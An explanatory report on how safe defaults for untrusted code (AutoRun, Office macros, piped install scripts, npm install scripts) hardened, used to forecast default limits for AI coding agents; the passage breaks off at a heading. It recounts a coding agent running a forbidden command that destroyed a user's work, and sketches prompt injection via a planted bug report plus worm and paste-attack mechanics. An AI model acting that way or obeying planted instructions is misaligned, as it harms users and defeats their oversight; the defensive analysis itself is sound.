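# How norms for running untrusted code hardened, and what that predicts for AI agents

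## What counts as tightening a default

Untrusted code is code that a person runs without checking it or having strong grounds to trust its author. Software developers run it routinely when they paste an installation command from a website, download a package (a reusable piece of code) from a stranger, start a container image that bundles a program with everything it needs, or add an extension to a browser. For years, few checks applied to these practices. Some later acquired safe defaults, some acquired only optional defences, and some hardly changed.

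An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or using a browser. The companies that sell agents are still deciding what an agent may do by default. The older practices for running untrusted code may help forecast those decisions, provided that "tightening" means the same thing in every case.

### A program with its user's full authority

On an ordinary desktop computer, a program can do nearly everything the person who started it can do. A script for resizing photographs can also read that person's saved passwords and send them to another machine without breaking into anything, because the account has permission for each step. The long-standing remedy is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University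 traces the principle to Jerome Saltzer's work of 1974 and 1975.

A sandbox puts the principle into effect by limiting which files and networks a program can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits. Inside a sandbox that contains one folder of photographs and no network connection, the resizing script can ruin the photographs but cannot reach the passwords. Both limits matter because, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, a program with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and a program with unrestricted access to the file system can escape the sandbox and reach the network.

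Most programs still run without tight limits on their access. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, blamed incentives more than technology. Security takes effort and gets in the way of work, and the damage had been small enough for people to live with. Users complain as soon as a program fails for lack of access, but too much access causes no visible problem until an audit or an attack. Lampson expected serious damage to change buyers' priorities, but only slowly unless there was a catastrophe. The history of untrusted code can test that prediction.

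### Why the default matters more than the setting

A default is what a product does when the user changes no settings, and many users change none. *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025) reports a survey of 3,242 broadband users in which 47 percent had never changed their router's default settings and 81 percent still had the original administrator password.

Developers are not much more diligent about turning on optional protections. The code-hosting site GitHub and npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, had long offered two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* (2022) reports that about 16.5 percent of active GitHub users and 6.44 percent of npm users had it in May 2022. GitHub then made it compulsory for selected contributors. *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024),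 also from GitHub, reports that nearly 95 percent of those who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. The groups differ, and users cannot simply switch off a requirement as they can a default, so 95 percent is better read as a ceiling on what a default might achieve.

AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program from a USB stick, is a closer test. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, used it to spread. In April 2009 Microsoft decided to restrict the feature, explaining in *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) that the rise in such malware justified a new balance between security and convenience. Windows 7 included the restriction. Users of the older Windows XP and Vista could download it from 25 August 2009, according to a note in Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009), but they had to find it themselves. Computerworld's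 *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports that Microsoft began to offer the fix as an optional update in February 2011 and later made it install automatically.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, AutoRun malware infections per scanned computer had fallen 59 percent on XP and 74 percent on Vista from their 2010 rates. The 2010 baseline is useful because the fix was already available as a download throughout that year. Microsoft had no control group, so other causes may have contributed, but the change in how the fix reached people is the most likely explanation for most of the drop. Computerworld also quotes Microsoft as saying that attempted infections fell on computers that were already protected, because fewer machines nearby were spreading the worms.

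### What an agent adds

A person can in principle read a downloaded script before running it, but an agent writes each command shortly before running it, so there is no finished program to inspect in advance, and even an agent from a trustworthy maker can write a harmful command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users, one of whom lost six hours of work when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran a command that discarded unsaved changes to a project. No attacker was involved, and the user's written instructions had prohibited such commands.

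Attackers can still get in through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise some bug reports, and one report tells any AI system to upload the project's password file. An agent that complies acts with the developer's authority. Well before language models, Lampson described "good but gullible programs" that take bad instructions. Agents widen this category a good deal because ordinary prose on any web page can serve as the instruction. They also run conventional untrusted code whenever they install a package or load a skill, which is a downloadable bundle of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do.

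The simplest defence is a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started out with prompts for every file change and shell command. If the agent proposed to delete a folder, the user saw the command and accepted or refused it. People who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them. One alternative is an automatic reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks the action in the person's place. Another is to sandbox the agent and drop most of the prompts.

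### Six dates for each practice

A practice rarely becomes safe on a single day, so writers who choose different dates will calculate different delays from the same history. This report uses six dates to distinguish the events.

| Date | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Common use | The practice is ordinary among the people it concerns |
| First public warning | Someone publishes a dated account of how the practice could do harm |
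| First serious incident | The practice causes documented harm outside a demonstration |
| First opt-in defence | A released product lets users switch a protection on |
| Change of default | A stable release protects users who change nothing |
| Removal of the old behaviour | No supported setting brings the unsafe behaviour back |

For AutoRun on XP and Vista, the fourth date is August 2009. The fifth falls between February and June 2011, when installation became automatic. The sixth is blank because the change did not affect CDs and DVDs, and Microsoft acknowledged in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (2011) that some customers would want to reverse it. Windows 7 needs a separate entry because its users had the safer default from the start.

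An announcement does not count as one of the six. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June a new default for install scripts, the commands inside a package that run automatically on installation. The version that blocks these scripts unless a project allows them came out on 8 July, according to Gooding (2026) in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, so July is the date to record.

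A lag is the time from a stated starting event to the change of default. The starting event has to be named because the same change can come ten years after the first warning but only six months after the first mass incident. The hazard rate is the estimated chance per year that a default not yet tightened will be tightened. If a group of practices spends a combined 100 years with unsafe defaults, and ten of those defaults are tightened in that time, the hazard rate is about 10 percent a year. The total includes the years from practices that never changed, because leaving them out would make tightening look faster and more certain than it was.

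### Four forms of tightening

The mildest way to tighten a default is to require the user's consent before code runs. Microsoft Office long disabled macros, small programs inside documents, until the reader clicked a button to enable them. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) points out that one click was enough. An attacker therefore only had to persuade the reader to click. Requiring consent counts as tightening if code previously ran without notice, but it protects people only as well as they judge the request.

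A vendor can instead use a sandbox to limit what code can reach. The code still runs and may still be hostile, but it has less to damage or steal. A third approach is to check who published the code, for instance by refusing programs that lack a recognised digital signature. This blocks unknown publishers, but not an attacker who has taken over a known publisher's account.

The fourth form delays or removes a capability. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for suggesting updates to the packages a project uses, has waited until a new release is at least three days old before proposing it, which gives others time to spot a malicious one. GitHub exempts security fixes from the wait. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet and removed the one-click button for enabling them.

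Attackers adapt to such changes. Proofpoint, a security company, found that the use of macros in malicious campaigns fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while attackers turned to container files and Windows shortcuts. Part of that fall came before the block reached users, so attackers may have been reacting to its announcement. The change still counts as tightening because it restricts what macros can do, but the shift to other file types means that a tightened default is weak evidence of less crime overall.

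These forms overlap with an older list of five defensive strategies by Lampson: isolate the system, exclude bad parties, restrict what they can do, recover from damage, and punish the culprits. Recovery and punishment come after the harm, and a backup cannot make a stolen password secret again. Automatic backups are therefore worth recording for agents, but they do not count as a tightening.

### What runs without a decision, and who decides on the rest

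An agent's default has at least two settings, which people often don't separate when they call an agent "locked down" or "autonomous". One setting determines which actions go ahead without a decision by anyone. The other determines who or what decides on the other actions: the user, an administrator, an automatic reviewer, or a fixed rule that always refuses.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes a similar separation for Codex between the sandbox, which limits what the agent can do, and the approval policy, which governs how it may exceed those limits. By default, the agent may edit files in the user's project and run routine commands there without confirmation. To go further, it must use the approval process, which has its own settings.

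Claude Code's permission modes change who decides whether a command can run outside its optional sandbox, but the sandbox stays the same. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent sometimes proposes to retry it outside. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user normally decides in manual mode and an automatic reviewer decides in auto mode. Another mode refuses every such retry, and the mode that bypasses permissions lets the retry run without review.

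A change in the decider, the person or system that approves actions, therefore needs separate treatment. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This changed who approves actions but not what an approved command can reach. Whether such a change reduces harm depends on how often each decider is wrong, which can't be determined from a settings page, so the record marks it as a change of decider. Requiring approval where none was required before is a tightening, and removing that requirement without replacing it with another limit is a loosening.

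### The rule, and an invented case

A change tightens a default if code or an agent can do less harm under the new default than under the old one. The test is to compare what the code or agent can do before and after the change on the machine of someone who installs the product and leaves its settings alone.

Fernway, an invented coding agent, runs every command with its user's full authority. In March its maker adds "guarded mode", which confines commands to the current project but is off unless the user turns it on in a menu. The maker announces a major security improvement, which is accurate for users who switch the mode on. Someone who installs Fernway in April and changes nothing still has an agent that can read every private file in the account, as it could in February. The March release is therefore recorded as the first opt-in defence. The default changes in November, when a new version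 switches guarded mode on for new installations. Existing users who keep their old settings remain exposed, so the entry has to say "new installations".

Real products differ in the same way. The blogger Robert notes that pnpm, an alternative tool for installing JavaScript packages, has held back new releases for 24 hours by default since April 2026. The npm tool has offered a delay since February 2026 but leaves it off, so only pnpm has tightened its default. Claude Code's sandbox was also off by default in October 2026, so it is an opt-in defence, regardless of its quality.

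Some changes are harder to score. If a vendor removes permission prompts and adds a sandbox, the agent can reach less but acts more often without asking the user, so the record should show that reach tightened and consent loosened. Blocking one wording of a command is not enough to count as tightening. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give the example of a rule against commands that begin with "rm -rf", which delete files. A script that deletes the same files gets past the rule. It helps prevent accidents, but the agent can still delete files.

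The rule is also narrower than an official standard with a similar name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, joint guidance with American and other agencies, calls a product "secure by default" if it resists prevalent attacks without extra steps or charges. That standard describes a finished state, and a default can tighten while still falling well short of it.

### A question that two people would resolve alike

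"Will AI agents get safer defaults by 2028?" has no agreed answer even after the fact. A usable version has blanks to fill:

> Will a new installation of the named product apply the named limit to the named action on the closing date, given that it did not on the starting date? The installation must be the latest stable release, on the named operating system and subscription plan, with no setting changed by the user or an administrator.

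For example, the filled-in question might be whether a new installation of Claude Code on macOS, under an individual Pro plan, will run the agent's shell commands inside an operating-system sandbox on 31 December 2027. It did not do so on 5 December 2026.

Filling in each blank prevents a real dispute. The plan matters because Anthropic's August change of reviewer did not at first cover Enterprise customers. The operating system matters because Anthropic offers its sandbox on macOS and Linux but not on native Windows. Even on a supported system, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start, so the question should assume that the vendor's required components are present.

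The answer depends on the vendor's documentation for the release current on the closing date, or on a test on a clean machine if the documentation is unclear. Previews and promises do not count. A gradual rollout counts once every new installation in the named group receives the limit. If setup offers a choice, the preselected option is the default; if none is preselected and the user must pick, the answer is no. The answer is also no if the change is suspended on the closing date, even if the vendor says it will return.

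## Install scripts piped from the web into a shell

Users install many developer tools by copying a line such as `curl https://example.com/install.sh | bash` from the tool's website and running it in a terminal (a window for typed commands). Curl downloads whatever the address returns, and the vertical bar, called a pipe, sends that text to bash, a shell, or program that carries out commands. Bash starts running the first lines while the rest are still downloading, and no copy stays on the disk to inspect later. Like any other program, the script has all of the user's permissions, and adding `sudo` to the line can give it control of the whole machine.

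Anyone who runs this line trusts the author to have written a harmless script, the server to send what the author wrote, and the connection to deliver it unaltered. They also trust the web page that gives the command, because a slightly different address would fetch a different script.

Developers knew the risk early on. In July 2016, the volunteer software project Pi-hole conceded "Yes, it's risky" in its post *cURLing and Piping To Bash*, noted that many people offered the method anyway, and left the choice to the reader.

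### Which dangers have done harm

If the connection drops during the download, bash may run only part of the script. In the discussion around Cyberax (2020), in *O_MAYEXEC*, a reader of the Linux news site LWN gave the example of a line meant to delete one temporary file, `rm -rf /tmp/my-temp-file`, which could arrive as `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything. The remedy is to put the whole script inside a function, a named block of commands that runs only when called, and call it on the last line. If the download stops early, bash never reaches the call.

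A malicious server can also send one script to a browser and another to a pipe. It first sends a command that makes bash wait a few seconds, then a lot of filler. While bash waits, it stops reading, so the pipe fills up and curl stops accepting data. If the server detects this stall, it sends a malicious ending, and if it doesn't, as with a browser, it sends a harmless one. A person who reads the script in a browser first may therefore approve text that bash never receives. Saving the file, reading it and running that saved copy avoids the problem. The blog idontplaydarts demonstrated the trick in April 2016. Pluimers (2016), in *Detecting the use of “curl”*, cited it as "another reason" not to pipe from curl to bash, so other warnings already existed.

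Both dangers are real, but the evidence for them is a worked example and a demonstration. There is a well-documented case, with real victims, of an intruder compromising a server and replacing an honest author's script.

### Codecov, January to April 2021

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Customers sent their results with the Bash Uploader, a script that their build servers could download from Codecov each time they tested new code. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), an intruder altered the script during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021.

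The intruder added one line that sent the address of the customer's code repository and every environment variable to an outside server. Environment variables are named values that programs on a machine can read, and build servers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The line ran silently, timed out after half a second and ignored errors, so even a failed theft would not have interrupted the customer's work.

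Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the break-in to a storage key left in an intermediate layer of a container image that the company had published. The intruder could use the key to overwrite the script in Google Cloud Storage.

On 1 April, a customer discovered the tampering when the downloaded script's checksum did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the string. Codecov repaired the script that day and told affected customers on 15 April. The check worked because the script and the published checksum were stored in different places. An intruder who can rewrite a script can also rewrite a checksum stored beside it on the same server, as *The curl*, a 2026 overview of the practice, points out.

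Still, nobody reported a mismatch for two months. Codecov admitted that it had never properly documented the check. On 5 May, *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) provided commands for it, which customers had to add to their own build instructions.

Codecov also replaced its keys, set up alerts for any change to the script, and rebuilt its public images to keep secrets out of them. It decided to replace the Bash Uploader with a digitally signed program, whose signature an intruder cannot forge without the company's signing key. But a signature protects only people whose software checks it. In its post-mortem, Codecov promised a program that customers can verify, which is weaker than one that refuses to run unverified.

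### The case for the practice

Defenders of piped installers argue that piping adds little risk, because anyone who installs a program is about to give its author full access to the machine anyway. A malicious author could put harmful code in the program instead of the installer, and hardly anyone reads the program either. The traditional alternative, downloading the source code and building it, usually involves running a configuration script with tens of thousands of machine-generated lines. Defenders regard truncated downloads and unencrypted connections as faults of particular scripts, which their authors can fix.

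Package registries, the public collections from which developers' tools download code, are not obviously safer. Cyberax observed that a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python, can also download a script and run it, and that `curl | bash` is "at least honest about its possible impact". Another reader, NYKevin, replied that researchers can examine a malicious package on a registry and warn others, whereas a website that served a bad script may be gone the next day.

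Codecov's customers were right about the company's honesty, so the defence holds for the author's intentions. It fails because it treats trusting the author as the same as trusting the author's server. The intruder needed to change only the copy that customers downloaded, not Codecov's source code.

A compiled program downloaded from the same storage without a check would have been just as exposed. The customers had no independent check on delivery, and piping a script into a shell makes such a check awkward because it saves no file to compare. Repeated downloads also increased the risk. A developer who fetched the script once in March might have received a clean copy, but a build server that fetched it many times a day was far more likely to hit one of the 108 windows. The claim that an installer adds little risk is therefore most convincing for a single installation by hand, from a vendor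 whose program the user would otherwise download from the same place without checking.

### What improved, and what tool makers still recommend

Install commands now normally use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and confirms the server's identity, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can no longer easily rewrite a script in transit. Popular installers now also use the function wrapper. Both fixes spread because a developer only has to make them once, with no effort from users.

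Checksums and signatures have also spread, but they help less. Anthropic's *Advanced setup*, the installation guide for Claude Code, describes a signed list of checksums for every release since version 2.1.89. To use it, a person has to import a key, compare its fingerprint, download the list, verify the signature and then check the program file. The list covers the program files but not the install script.

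In September 2026 the same guide still recommended `curl -fsSL https://claude.ai/install.sh | bash` on macOS and Linux, and an equivalent command on Windows. It also listed package managers, including Linux ones that check signatures automatically. The recommended method has one security advantage, since it updates Claude Code in the background, while most of the alternatives leave updates to the user by default.

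Many tools besides Claude Code have instructions for installing them by piping a script from the web into a shell. Push Security's *InstallFix* names the Mac package manager Homebrew, the Rust programming language, nvm, Bun and oh-my-zsh among hundreds of widely used examples. It describes the security model as "trust the domain". Push Security sells protection against attacks that exploit this practice, but anyone can check the list against the tools' own websites.

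### Attackers who ask for a paste

Criminals exploit the same habit in people who have never heard of curl. In an attack called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error or a fake test that the visitor is human. When the visitor clicks a button, the page silently copies a command, then explains how to open a command window, paste the command and press Enter. Microsoft (2025) first saw the technique between March and June 2024. One campaign that May sent tens of thousands of emails to organisations in the United States and Canada, and by August 2025 such campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* reports that the security company ESET measured a rise of more than 500 percent in the first half of 2025, which made ClickFix the second most common method of attack after phishing.

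Criminals can more easily trick people into pasting a malicious command when genuine software is installed the same way. In March 2026, Push Security described near-perfect copies of the Claude Code installation page, which criminals promoted through Google search ads. Only the commands differed, and they installed a program that steals passwords. Some copies then sent the visitor on to the real site. The criminals needed no false error message because the visitor had come to paste a command. A month later, Expel's *InstallFix* called such pages commonplace.

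Windows Terminal already had a partial defence. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) describes how it warns anyone who pastes text containing a line break, though the warning helps only people who suspect something is wrong. Microsoft thinks the warning may have pushed attackers towards the Run dialog, a small Windows box for starting programs. If so, the effect did not last. The Hacker News (2026) reports a February campaign that directed victims back to Windows Terminal, and Microsoft warned of another in September.

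Apple went further in March 2026 with macOS 26.4. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that an alert now stops people who do not regularly use Terminal from pasting commands copied from places like websites, chat agents or email apps, unless they click "Paste Anyway". A separate alert blocks commands that contain known malware. The feature is on by default, according to Moonlock's *Apple explains why macOS 26 blocks pasted Terminal commands* (2026).

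This is stricter than the earlier system, which allowed such a paste without a warning, but regular Terminal users, the main audience for piped installers, are exempt from the general alert. A newcomer following Anthropic's genuine instructions appears to meet Apple's conditions for the alert, as does a victim of the false page. A newcomer who correctly clicks "Paste Anyway" also gets practice at dismissing an alert they should heed when the instructions are malicious.

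Browser makers followed later in the year. *Opera's new security feature stops copy paste attacks from malicious websites* (Dent, 2026) reported Opera's version in July. In October, Google added alerts for malicious copied commands to Chrome's Enhanced Protection (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*). Users must opt in to Enhanced Protection, although Google said in 2025 that more than a billion people had done so. The protection reduces privacy, because Chrome can send copied text to Google for checking (Gangwar, 2026, *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*).

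### A default without an owner

One company maintains npm and could turn off package install scripts for everyone by releasing a new version. Nobody can do that for piped installers, because piping a script from the web into a shell combines separate products.

Curl writes text to its output and cannot reliably detect which program will read it. Bash accepts commands from a pipe as it does from a keyboard, without a record of where they came from. The LWN discussion was about a proposal to have programs like bash notify Linux when they open a file to run it, so that Linux could block it. NYKevin pointed out that the check would miss piped text, since bash never opens it as a file.

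A tool maker who drops the one-line install command gives new users more work and doesn't change any other tool's instructions. The benefit to the maker is also hard to see, because most people who use a piped installer never come to harm.

The maker of the operating system has the most control over pasted commands. In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) analyzed the new Mac protection and found that macOS notifies an Apple security program of each paste, including the source, the destination and the text, in time to block it. Apple does not let other companies' security tools receive that notice. Wardle's free tool, BlockBlock, had added a paste check in February that watches for the keyboard shortcut. No paste check would have protected Codecov's customers, because their build servers fetched the script automatically.

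The record therefore needs separate entries for piped installers and for scam commands on the Mac. An empty cell means the change had not happened by 5 December 2026. "By" means the date given is the earliest firm one, and the change may have happened earlier.

| Date | Piped install scripts | Scam commands pasted into Mac Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Common use | By July 2016 | Unknown |
| First public warning | By April 2016 | By June 2024, about Windows |
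| First serious incident | By January 2021 (Codecov) | By August 2025 |
| First opt-in defence | By April 2021 (Codecov's checksum) | By February 2026 (BlockBlock) |
| Change of default | | March 2026, for people who rarely use Terminal |
| Removal of the old behaviour | | |

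## Package registries and code that runs at install

In early 2016, Saccone argued in *npm hydra worm disclosure* that installing a package by name was as risky as piping a web page into a shell, even though it feels safer. A developer who installed one package from npm let hundreds of strangers run commands on the machine.

### How one name becomes hundreds of packages

A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs in a file called `package.json`. When a developer runs `npm install`, npm downloads each package on the list, then the packages those packages list, and so on until nothing is missing. Most packages in the resulting dependency tree are several levels down, and the developer has often never heard of them.

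Dependency lists usually give a range of versions for each package. The entry `^1.4.0` accepts version 1.4.0 and any later release below 2.0.0, and npm normally installs the newest one in that range. If a publisher releases version 1.4.1, the new code can therefore enter other people's projects without anyone editing them. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact versions in use, but in 2016 developers had to create one with a separate command.

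Until July 2026, any package in the dependency tree could also include an install script, which npm ran automatically with all of the user's permissions. Saccone counted 463 packages in the tree of PhoneGap, a tool for building phone apps. The owners of 276 npm accounts could publish new versions of these packages, and so could run commands on the computer of anyone who installed them.

Install scripts had legitimate uses. Some packages contain C++ code that has to be compiled for the user's type of computer. Others download a large program that does not belong in the registry, as the browser-automation package Puppeteer does with a copy of Chromium. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026) cites academic research from 2022 that found only about 2.2 percent of npm packages used install scripts. The share of projects affected was larger because a single project can install hundreds of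 packages. If PhoneGap's 463 dependencies had been a random sample, about ten would have had a script.

### The worm that npm decided to risk

Saccone realised that install scripts could carry a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. npm kept publishers logged in until they logged out, so a script on a publisher's machine could publish packages in that person's name.

The attacker would first trick one publisher into installing an infected package. Its install script would publish a new package containing the worm, add it as a dependency to every package the victim maintained, and re-release each one as a minor bug fix. Projects that accepted bug fixes automatically would install the worm, and any publisher working on them would pass it on. One careless installation by any of PhoneGap's 276 publishers would have been enough to infect the project.

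Saccone reported the problem to npm, then an independent company, on 4 January 2016. Four days later npm replied that the scripts worked as intended and that it did not plan a fix. In March the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notices about software flaws, made the problem public in VU#319816, *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). CERT/CC offered workarounds but knew of no practical solution.

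npm did not deny that the attack would work, but in *Package install scripts vulnerability* it judged that the usefulness of install scripts outweighed the risk of worms. It told CERT/CC that any measure short of disabling the scripts would mean trying to predict what each one would do, which is impossible in general. If a worm appeared, npm would halt all publishing and remove the infected versions. Users who disagreed could add `--ignore-scripts` to the install command or make it their permanent setting.

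Snyk's *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016) called the problem more an "insecure default" than a vulnerability. In April 2016, *Defeating the npm worm* objected that npm had not changed any default settings and so had not really addressed the threat. npm's reasoning also left out a workable option that it adopted ten years later, which was to ask each project to name the packages whose scripts it needed.

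In the meantime, few people used the optional defence, `--ignore-scripts`. Robert reports almost never seeing it switched on in production. It blocked the scripts a project needed along with the rest, so anyone who used it had to work out which packages had stopped working.

Turning off scripts also left a way for packages to run code. A package can use a Git repository as a dependency, and that repository could contain a settings file that sets which program npm uses as Git. An attacker could set this to a malicious program, which npm would then run. In February 2026, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) announced a way to refuse Git dependencies, but npm still allowed them by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

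### From eslint-scope to Shai-Hulud

On 12 July 2018, an intruder used a publisher's account to release a malicious version of eslint-scope, a component of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. Its install script looked for npm access tokens, the stored keys that let a computer publish without a password. npm estimated in its *Incident report* (2018) that the intruder could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, but it found no evidence that anyone had taken or used them. According to jamie.build's *How to build an npm worm*, the script was meant to spread to other publishers, but a bug stopped it and led people to report it immediately. npm continued to run install scripts by default after the attack. It searched the registry for similar code and, according to its *Community questions following the eslint security incident* (2018), found no other package with an identical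 payload.

A working worm, Shai-Hulud, reached npm in September 2025. It stole publishers' tokens and used them to release infected versions of their packages, each with an added install script. It compromised more than 500 packages that month, and a second wave followed in November.

In March 2026, attackers stole a token from the lead maintainer of axios, a library with about 83 million downloads a week, and published two malicious versions. The harmful code was in an extra dependency that both versions listed but axios never used. That package's install script downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely, then deleted itself and replaced `package.json` with a clean one. Semgrep reports that the first infection came 89 seconds after publication.

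The attacks grew larger over the next few months. On 19 May, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour (Rojas, 2026, *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines*). In June they compromised packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Robert counted 57 affected packages, while Rojas cites a Microsoft count of more than 140.

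The worm Miasma, also active that spring or early summer, ran code at install without a declared install script. Gooding explains that it added a small file called `binding.gyp`, which normally describes C++ code to compile. When npm found this file, it automatically started the compiling tool, and the file's contents made the tool run the attacker's commands. Security scanners that checked only declared scripts missed it. Pinggy's *npm v12 Is Disabling Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reports that the worm affected 57 packages in under two hours.

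These speeds make the company's 2016 plan less effective, because halting publication can stop a worm from spreading further but can't recover a password that a script sent out in the first two minutes.

### Bun and pnpm move first

Two alternatives to npm had already taken a different approach. Bun, a toolkit that runs JavaScript and installs packages, runs a dependency's install scripts only if the package is on a trusted list. Bun's *Lifecycle scripts* explains that running arbitrary code is a security risk. The default list includes some well-known packages, and a project can replace it with its own.

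The maintainers of pnpm considered the same change after an attacker put malware in an install script of rspack, a tool that prepares JavaScript code for release. In the project's public discussion, one user replied that a trusted list might not have helped, because people would probably have trusted rspack. That objection is correct for a package that is already approved, but it does not apply to an attack like the one on axios, where the script arrived in a package that nobody had seen before. The maintainers made the change without a built-in trusted list, and pnpm 10 began blocking install scripts on 7 January 2025.

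npm had rejected a similar proposal in 2021 as too disruptive. On 14 May 2026, JamieMagee (2026), in *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in*, tried again, citing Shai-Hulud and axios and pointing out that npm's main competitors already blocked the scripts. The new proposal dealt with the old objection by introducing the change in stages. Version 11.16.0 would still run every script but warn about the ones nobody had approved, and only the next major version would block them. One commenter wanted npm to abolish install scripts altogether. Another answered that most packages had moved to ready-made programs for each type of computer, but that a few still had no alternative.

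By June, GitHub, which now runs npm, was calling install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). npm 12 came out on 8 July, 55 days after the proposal.

### How approval works in npm 12

According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows it. This restriction includes the automatic compilation that Miasma exploited. npm 12 also needs the user's permission to fetch dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses outside the registry. Blocking Git dependencies by default closes the hole in `--ignore-scripts`. The project's own scripts still run.

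Suppose a project uses canvas, a drawing library that may need compiling. According to documentation from npm, approval works like this:

1. The developer runs `npm install`. npm downloads canvas, skips its script, and names it in a list at the end.
2. `npm install-scripts ls` shows every package that still needs a decision.
3. `npm install-scripts approve canvas` records the approval in `package.json`, along with the exact version, for example `canvas@1.2.3`.
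4. `npm rebuild` runs the script that the developer has just approved.

The developer then saves `package.json` with the rest of the project, so colleagues and build servers use the same list. A refusal covers all versions of a package and stays in place if the developer later runs a command to approve everything else. An approval covers one version by default, so canvas needs review again after an update. A developer can instead approve all future versions, which saves work but also approves any version an intruder might publish.

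During the debate over the proposal, a commenter named AllanOricil asked npm to tie each approval to a fingerprint of the script. JamieMagee replied that a script often calls other programs, so npm would have to fingerprint all of them and ask again after every update, and people would start approving scripts without checking them. The lock file already detects any change to a package whose version number stays the same. AllanOricil then described a case it does not detect. An approved script can download "the latest version" of a tool from a website, and the website can start sending a different file while the package stays the same.

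The review screen shows the command a script will run, but not which files the script reads or which sites it contacts, so a developer who sees `node install.js` has to open the file to learn what it does. `approve --all` accepts every pending script at once, and a developer with a broken build and a deadline has good reason to use it.

### Why npm skips the script and carries on

When npm 12 finds an unapproved script, it prints a warning and finishes the installation. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting, intended mainly for build servers, makes it stop with an error instead. pnpm 11 stops by default.

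The default is probably a warning rather than an error because the 2021 proposal failed. An error would stop the whole installation over one unreviewed script deep in the dependency tree, even if the project could do without that script. A warning lets most projects upgrade without any work, which matters because projects that put off the upgrade don't get its protection.

The drawback is that skipping an install script can cause a later failure that looks unrelated. If npm skips compiling bcrypt, a package for protecting passwords, the installation succeeds but the program crashes when it tries to load the missing part. Gooding's list of other packages that need approval includes better-sqlite3, node-sass, and tools that download a browser or similar program, such as Cypress, Playwright, Puppeteer and Electron. Rojas reports that maintainers of smaller libraries have had to add instructions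 about the new step because users were getting a confusing "missing module" error.

### What still gets through

A malicious package can put its code in the library itself, where it runs when the developer's program loads the library. npm conceded this in 2016, and it is still true of npm 12. Most people install a library to use it, so they would still run the malicious code. The new default does reduce the harm. A package that a project downloads but never loads, like the one in the axios attack, can no longer do anything by itself, and a build server that installs packages without running them is safer.

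Attackers have other ways to start their code. In a case reported by The Hacker News (2026), they hid it in two packages, in a task for the editor VS Code that ran when someone opened the project folder. The security company JFrog suggested that the attackers may have been trying to stay "compatible" with npm 12. If so, they would have had to act quickly, because the packages went up on 25 May, eleven days after the proposal for the new default became public and two weeks before GitHub announced it.

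A larger attack came four weeks after the release, on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library, and released a worm called ChainDrop. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the worm compromised more than 430 packages. The first malicious releases had valid signed records of their origin because the attackers had used the project's normal publishing process.

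Microsoft found that ChainDrop typically ran through a `preinstall` script, which npm 12 blocks by default. Semgrep had argued in June that npm would probably have prevented much of the year's damage by making this change after the first Shai-Hulud attacks. That is plausible for people who would have upgraded, but ChainDrop's spread suggests that many publishers' machines and build servers were still running install scripts a month after npm began blocking them by default.

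One likely reason is that many developers use the version of npm bundled with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node.js 26.4.0 included npm 11.17.0, which warns about unapproved scripts but still runs them. In July the npm team hoped to put npm 12 into existing releases of Node.js 24 and 26, but the decision was up to the Node.js release team. No adoption figures for npm 12 appear to be public, so it is unclear what share of developers have its safer default.

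### Python's source packages

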